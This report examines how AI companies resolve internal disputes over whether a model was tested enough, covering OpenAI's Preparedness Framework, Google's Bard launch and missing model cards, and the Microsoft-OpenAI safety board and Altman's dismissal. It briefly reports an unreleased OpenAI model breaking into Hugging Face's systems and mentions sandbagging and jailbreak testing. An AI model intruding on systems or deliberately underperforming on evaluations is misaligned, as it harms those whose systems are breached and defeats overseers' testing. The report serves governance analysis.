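# How AI companies settle internal disputes over whether a model has been tested enough to release

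## Who decides that a model has been tested enough

A pre-release evaluation is any test of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards that people inside or outside the company run before the model is released. The results go to the people who can release the model, delay it or restrict its use. These people sometimes disagree with the testers, or with each other, about whether the testing was enough. Since 2022, such disagreements at Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have become public.

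### What companies test

Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Others examine behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its users, invents facts or ignores limits it has been given. Testers also probe the safeguards, the measures that reduce a model's risks, such as refusal training, monitoring, access limits and security. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people try to make the model do harm or break its rules.

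Companies report their tests in a system card, which they publish with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), health advice, false statements, deception, dangerous abilities and "monitorability" (roughly, how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions). It also covers outside tests by the British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research.

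Which version of a model the testers get matters a good deal. The checkpoint they test, a version saved at one stage of training, may differ from the one released. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on snapshots from different stages of training, according to the company's submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Even a single checkpoint can give different answers under different safeguards. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of one checkpoint for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the external biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused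 such requests all along.

### Why a clean result does not settle the question

When testers fail to find a dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the tests may have been too weak to reveal it. A model's performance depends on its instructions, its tools and the time it has to work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules linking test results to required safeguards, therefore asks testers to use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

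Companies sometimes underestimate what a model can do. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

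An invented example shows how little a short test can exclude. Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a complete computer intrusion, and it fails in all 20 attempts. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent and equally difficult. The chance of 20 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^20. To find the highest success rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

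(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The test result is therefore still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 14%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass with no successes 36% of the time. If the testers make 200 attempts and all fail, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.5%.

Whether a 1.5% success rate is low enough depends partly on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker who can try 100 times has roughly a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody intervenes. The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble real attacks. If the testers gave the model an hour and basic tools, while a determined attacker would give it a week and much better ones, the 200 failures don't measure how often that attacker would succeed.

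Two careful reviewers could therefore accept every number here and still disagree about release. One might accept the remaining risk because monitoring would catch most attackers long before their hundredth attempt. The other might refuse because nobody had tried the better tools and a successful attack could do irreversible damage. They could also disagree about whether more evidence is worth the time. If an expert needs half a day to set up and check each attempt, 20 attempts take two working weeks and 200 take 20 weeks.

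Standard risk management separates risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria chosen beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The published criteria are loose, which is a problem for the two reviewers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no figure for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the rules on safeguards for specifying no level of assurance and so committing the company to little. That is a fair objection to the overall judgement, though OpenAI does commit to setting pass marks for individual automated tests and safeguards.

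### OpenAI's decision chain, step by step

The current public version of the Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. It covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. For each, OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot's handling of a distressed user falls outside these categories, so this chain does not govern every release dispute at OpenAI.

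OpenAI's process begins with automated tests. Each has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

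For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants such requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

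The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

| Who | Part in the decision | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Run the tests and report the results | None |
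| Outside experts | Give an opinion if the Safety Advisory Group wants one | None |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the evidence and recommends next steps | None; leadership can decide without it |
| Chief executive or designee | Makes the final decision | Yes |
| Board and its safety committee | Review decisions and demand information | Yes; the board can reverse a decision |

The Safety Advisory Group sits in the middle of the chain but has limited power. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any decision the group itself has to make. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning delay a decision by withholding its advice. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so if the chief executive overrules a recommendation, the board committee can ask to see the record. Employees can request a summary of the test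 results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the framework.

OpenAI may soon replace these rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach extending beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has a "Preparedness Assessment"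 covering the same three kinds of ability. The April 2025 text therefore remains the best public description of who decides.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had apparently not done so by 1 September 2026, when it placed its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

### Four kinds of dispute

People who say a model has not been tested enough may mean different things, and resolving one complaint may not resolve another.

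People who say a model has not been tested enough may mean that testers had too little time. The Preparedness Framework sets no minimum for how long testers must have with a model before its planned release date. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after receiving access, and it had the updated launch candidates for only the last seven of those days. Delaying a release can give testers enough time, but somebody has to accept the commercial cost.

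More testing time helps little if testers examine an outdated checkpoint, an unrealistic attack, or a danger that matters less than one nobody has looked at. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the tracked categories and assigned it to other policies. Even an excellent cybersecurity test will do little to reassure someone who thinks a chatbot's influence over its users is the main danger.

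People can also disagree about how to interpret a result that everyone accepts. These disputes are usually about whether the testers must show that a model is dangerous or the company must show that it is not. The 2025 framework allows, but does not require, the Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a model is below a threshold when the automated tests stay under their warning scores. OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not "rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and that it tightened security and paused some internal work before it had a firm answer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, describes the same practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out.

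Finally, people may agree about the evidence but dispute who has the right to decide, and more testing will not resolve that dispute. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who considers the remaining risk too high can argue and can take the concern to someone with more authority. The member cannot withhold a required signature, because the framework does not require one.

Disputes tend to mix these complaints. For instance, people who object to a short testing window are often also objecting to whoever set the release date.

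### How far to trust the evidence

Governance documents are the best evidence of who was supposed to decide, but they don't reliably show what happened in a particular case, because a company can follow its rules, bend them or hold a meeting they don't provide for.

Sworn testimony gives a more direct account of events. Witnesses face penalties for lying, and opposing lawyers can question them. But a witness may be recalling a conversation from years earlier, may have a stake in the lawsuit, and mostly answers the questions lawyers choose to ask.

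Companies' own accounts often contain dates, test results and technical detail that nobody else could supply, but the companies choose what to leave out. A statement against a company's interest, such as Pachocki's admission that OpenAI had underestimated a model, deserves more weight than a company's praise for its own caution.

A dissenting employee's account can sometimes reach the public only through anonymous press reports. Readers cannot easily judge how much an unnamed source saw or what grievance the source may have, so these reports need support from documents or named witnesses. A company's denial does not settle the matter either. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and added the company's reply that the team remained. Without further evidence, an outsider can establish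 little more than that the two accounts conflict.

All of these sources over-represent disputes that went badly. If a tester objects, gets another week and is satisfied with the result, nobody has much reason to resign, leak or testify. The record stays inside the company, and the public sees a system card that gives reasons for the release, perhaps with redactions. Outside assessors may not see much more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme looked much more restrictive. The known cases can therefore show how a decision process fails under strain, but not how often testers get their way. A company with no public disputes does not necessarily have the best testing, since it may only be better at keeping its arguments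 private.

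## Google's Bard in 2023: reviewers advised against release

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Earlier that month, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had recommended blocking the release. According to press reports, their manager removed the recommendation from their assessment.

Most of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from two investigations published in April 2023. The New York Times article, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Love and Alba, 2023) drew on internal documents and 18 current and former Google workers. Most of these people were anonymous,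 but the manager replied to both outlets under her own name.

### The pressure to launch

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people told the Times. ChatGPT made the company more willing to take risks, and in December 2022 senior leaders declared a "code red".

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met research and safety executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful internal body. He told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Jen Gennai, who directed the group charged with upholding Google's AI principles, Responsible Innovation, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she recalled Walker telling the executives, "This is the company priority," and asking for their concerns so that they could "get in line". Some executives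 said they would maintain safety standards.

That December, Gennai also warned her group that it might have to compromise. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. Products still needed 100% on child safety, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Love and Alba do not report Bard's scores, so it is unclear whether the lower threshold affected its release.

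Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had posted an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. The complaints gave Google warning of the problem, but they don't show how often Bard gave dangerous answers, because people tend to post the worst ones. Other employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

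### What happened to the assessment

Gennai's team had already recorded concerns that chatbots could give false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. In March, two of her reviewers submitted their assessment of Bard. They believed it was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its imminent release.

Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Love and Alba, also citing anonymous sources, report that she "overruled" the assessment.

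Gennai told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

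Much of this is compatible with what the anonymous sources said. Gennai could have added some risks while toning down others. Her explanation also fits the claim that she removed the recommendation, since she thought the reviewers should not have made one. The accounts still conflict on whether she understated the dangers or corrected the reviewers' mistakes. Settling that would require comparing the two versions of the document, and neither is public.

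Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, so the reviewers may have influenced the form of the launch even though they failed to stop it. Pichai called Bard "an early experiment" in his launch announcement, quoted by the news site VOI, and invited people in the United States and Britain to sign up. Employees, however, told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment.

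A limited launch reduces harm by limiting how many people use the product while the company fixes it. But a person who signs up and asks about scuba diving still depends on the guardrails and disclaimers for their safety, and the reviewers had already found Bard's safeguards inadequate. Google promised stronger ones, but neither investigation reports a test of whether the improvements were enough.

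### How an edit can decide the outcome

A risk assessment contains findings, such as examples of dangerous advice, and usually some judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. If a manager passes on only the findings, senior leaders receive a list of problems to manage and may never learn that the reviewers thought the product should not be released. They can then approve the launch without having to reject the reviewers' advice or explain why they disagree with it.

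A company can have good reasons to let managers edit assessments. Reviewers make mistakes and may apply different standards, and the company may want its leaders, who can weigh a product's benefits against its risks, to make the final decision. Gennai's position resembles the standard separation between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. But whether the safeguards work well enough is partly a technical question, and the reviewers were better placed to answer it than a group of executives. A manager who disagrees with the reviewers can attach a correction without changing their conclusion.

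Keeping records of senior-level decisions does not solve this problem. OpenAI's current rules, for example, require the company to document its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so a board committee can see when the chief executive has overruled one. But that record would not show a recommendation that a manager had removed before the group met.

Google's reviewers also had little formal power. Two employees told Love and Alba that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. Review by Gennai's team was required only for Google Cloud's customer deals and products and for research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Staff responsible for safety said they had been told not to get in the way of generative AI products.

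The senior leaders who approved Bard have not been identified. Neither investigation reports that the assessment went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, although some of its members may have been involved. It is also unclear whether the leaders saw the reviewers' original version or heard about the recommendation some other way. They might well have approved the launch even if they had read the recommendation, given that Pichai was already pushing for it. The evidence that a manager could change what the decision-makers read is therefore stronger than the evidence that her edit caused the release.

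### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

The "experimental" label caused another argument two years later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of the company's public commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google had promised to publish reports with safety evaluations and adversarial testing results for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar transparency pledges under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

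A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Tulsee Doshi of Google told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". That label, which had been a reason for reviewers not to advise on Bard's launch, was now a reason to delay publishing the safety results for a model that people outside the company could already use.

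Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's release. The company called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the card "meager". He thought Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding the results until every Google user had the model. Google's statements suggest the second explanation, but the short card gave outsiders little to check them against.

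Google later provided more detail, updating its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 9 May. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes what appears to be this expanded card as 17 pages long, with about eight pages on severe risks and half a page on external evaluations. Google had published the technical report by 1 August, when its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it.

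Google has since published more, and sooner. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it released a report explaining how it had tested the model against its capability thresholds and why it considered the model safe to deploy. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers Google's next major model, runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on independent testing and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. However, the report is dated October, after Google had announced the model on 30 September 2026 and offered it to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's safety approach on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

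### Who approves a release now

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) took effect on 17 April. It covers severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Google must assess a new frontier model's dangerous abilities before its first external release, with an exception for small, low-risk releases.

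If the model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches one, staff add safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. At the higher thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, they must also write a safety case. Google can release the model to outside users only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' public models when judging that risk. It could therefore give less weight to a reviewer's objection because a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

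The exception lets the same governance function approve a release to a few trusted testers, for example, without the full assessment of dangerous abilities. Bard's public launch would probably have been too broad to qualify. The framework would not have covered most of the complaints about Bard anyway, because problems like bad diving advice are not severe risks as it defines them. Google handles such problems through other reviews.

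The framework does not identify the governance function. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases, and describes separate reviews for the many products built on those models. The forum is probably the governance function that the framework refers to, though Google does not say so explicitly. This arrangement is at least clearer than approval by an unnamed group of leaders, as in 2023, and unlike the Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, the forum belongs to a single company. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, which advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of very advanced AI but has no stated role in approving individual releases.

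Google's framework scored poorly on governance in a December 2025 comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" earned less credit. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

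| Area | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 12% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Google was above the median in every area except governance, where it came tenth. That area includes decision-making, audits, board oversight, advisory bodies and people who can challenge management. Four companies' frameworks described or mentioned a senior risk officer or a similar role, but Google's did not.

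The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so Google's internal procedures could be better than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that assessments using a wider range of evidence rank Google well above Meta, which scored slightly higher than Google here. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came second on governance.

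The scoring predates version 3.1, in which Google added a three-sentence governance section. Google states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews have "escalation procedures", but it does not describe them. A member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update's earlier risk thresholds and stronger security but complained that Google had not explained who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also describes the Launch Review forum only briefly, without giving its membership, its voting rules or any way for a dissenting reviewer to reach it directly.

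## GPT-4 and the joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. A model could still reach users before the board had assessed it, whereas Google's reviewers had assessed Bard before their manager changed their conclusion. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, reportedly without the board's approval. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, later testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her another model could skip the board.

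Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's mission as a nonprofit. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers called most of those who criticised Altman. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whose account of these events was right.

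### What the safety board was for

Microsoft described the safety board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies had agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", such as its use in a Microsoft product. Teams from both companies then wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including red-teaming and outside evaluations where appropriate. After the joint review, a new OpenAI model could not appear in Bing until Microsoft had separately reviewed and passed the finished product, which could have safeguards that the model alone lacked.

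Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the joint process in 2021 and had used it for several models, including GPT-4. In its description, Microsoft did not name the safety board's members, explain what happened when the two companies disagreed, or give the thresholds. It also did not make clear whether a trial with a small number of users counted as a release.

A joint board makes sense when one company builds a model and another offers it to users, since each may notice risks the other has missed. With a joint board, each company also depends on the other to report its plans.

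The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole company for its nonprofit parent and could dismiss the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of those directors, had a low opinion of the early reviews. She testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

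### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

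Kokotajlo's account was partly secondhand, and Microsoft contradicted it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the claim about the India tests was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

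Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, after first denying it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports this, summarizing an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based the investigation on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Microsoft had good reason to stand by its denial if it could, so the admission is strong evidence that Kokotajlo was right about the model.

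Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" also fits awkwardly with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dated the joint process to 2021. The companies may have renamed or reorganised the body while keeping the process, in which case a review process already existed at the time of the India test.

Two other sources support Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft lacked approval. The New Yorker reported it, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in court in May 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it.

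It is less clear what OpenAI knew beforehand. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that its leadership did not hear of the test at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff who worked with Microsoft and did not learn that the test had gone ahead. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, summarising a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes a similar warning about Bing in general, in which OpenAI told Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead.

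In February 2023, a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which Bing's chatbot declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have encountered similar behaviour months earlier. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the tests in India or what it might have learned from them.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test informally. According to Madhyamam, someone told one of them, Tasha McCauley, after a board meeting. Altman had not mentioned the test during the meeting. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. These accounts do not establish whether Altman already knew about the test, so they do not show whether he withheld the news.

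Campbell objected because OpenAI needed safety processes that people reliably followed before its models became more powerful, though she did not think this model had posed a huge risk. Trying a model on a limited number of users also has some merit, because they often find faults that red-teamers miss. Microsoft recommended releasing products in stages for this reason in its 2023 paper. But the users in India did not know they were trying GPT-4, and OpenAI was still months away from releasing it. By the time of its release, GPT-4 had been tested for longer than many later models were.

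Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". If he was right, Microsoft faced no consequences for skipping the review and had little reason to submit its next small test.

### How Murati checked what Altman told her

Jurors watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

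The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, an updated and cheaper version of GPT-4. Peters describes it only as one of OpenAI's GPT models, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker's reporting to identify it. McCauley also named GPT-4 Turbo when she testified about the same statement. OpenAI announced the model on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors announced Altman's dismissal.

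Murati went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She called this "misalignment" between the two men. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

Her check was simple, but she was senior enough to question the general counsel and then send the model for review. A junior employee might have accepted the chief executive's word, or doubted it but been unable to act.

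Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra. That conflicts with Murati's testimony that she sent the model to the safety board. David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, said that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's version of the facts was true. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* says McCauley testified that Altman's false statement concerned the model's launch "in India". This appears to merge two episodes, since the India test took place in 2022.

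Altman testified on 12 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that when Molo listed the former colleagues who had accused Altman under oath of lying or misleading them, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026) quotes him telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." His lawyers filed a brief objecting to Molo's questioning, according to Tech Brew. Altman's general denials do not explain why his account of the legal advice differed from Kwon's.

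Murati's testimony shows that she heard two conflicting accounts and believed Kwon's. It does not prove that Altman lied, because he could have misunderstood or overstated narrower advice. If Murati had not checked, an honest mistake would have kept the model from the safety board just as a lie would have.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Altman. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), they were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The next day, the directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

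Sutskever had started the process by telling Toner about his concerns. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he confirmed sending a 52-page memo to the independent directors. In the memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. According to Field, much of Sutskever's information, including screenshots and records of text messages, came from Murati.

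The directors had other complaints besides the two safety reviews. Testimony and press reports mention at least six:

| Complaint | What witnesses or journalists reported | Link to pre-release review |
|---|---|---|
| India test | Microsoft tested GPT-4 without approval, and the directors heard informally | Direct |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman misstated the legal department's view | Direct |
| ChatGPT | Altman did not tell the directors about the launch | Indirect: the directors could not ask about its safety |
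| OpenAI's startup fund | Altman did not disclose his ownership stake | None |
| Toner's place on the board | Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed | None |
| Management | Altman undermined executives and set them against one another | None |

Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley told the court that the directors relied mainly on the information they received to oversee OpenAI's business, and that they could not trust that information enough to make informed decisions.

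TechCrunch calls the India test one of the "red flags" that led to the dismissal, but the test happened about a year earlier, so it was probably part of the background. Toner testified that more recent complaints from Murati and Sutskever had materially strengthened the directors' concerns. The directors reportedly objected to how Altman handled information. They did not claim that GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo was too dangerous to release.

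At the trial, Altman refused to concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and instead blamed his firing on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### Altman's return and the law firm's review

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire them all. Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. Altman returned on 22 November after insisting on a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

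The employees who signed the letter wanted Altman back, but they did not necessarily approve of his approach to safety. Campbell signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Employees also had money at stake, since the board dismissed Altman during a planned sale of their shares. Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process.

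Toner complained that Murati had not told her own team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision. Employees therefore had little information beyond the directors' vague announcement, while one of the main sources of the complaints was publicly backing Altman. The directors could dismiss a chief executive they did not trust, but they could not make the decision last without support from staff and Microsoft.

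OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions on 8 March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board expressed full confidence in him, and he rejoined it.

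The finding about product safety can be consistent with the testimony about skipped reviews, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive's statements about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is unsafe. But the two concerns are hard to separate completely when directors depend on the chief executive to tell them whether a product has passed its review. Toner and McCauley responded to the findings by saying that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

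OpenAI published only a short summary, not a full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the India test or Murati's conversation with Kwon. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers represented at the trial, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Her ties to Musk are a reason for caution, but her complaint is fair when applied to the summary.

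### A review depends on someone asking for it

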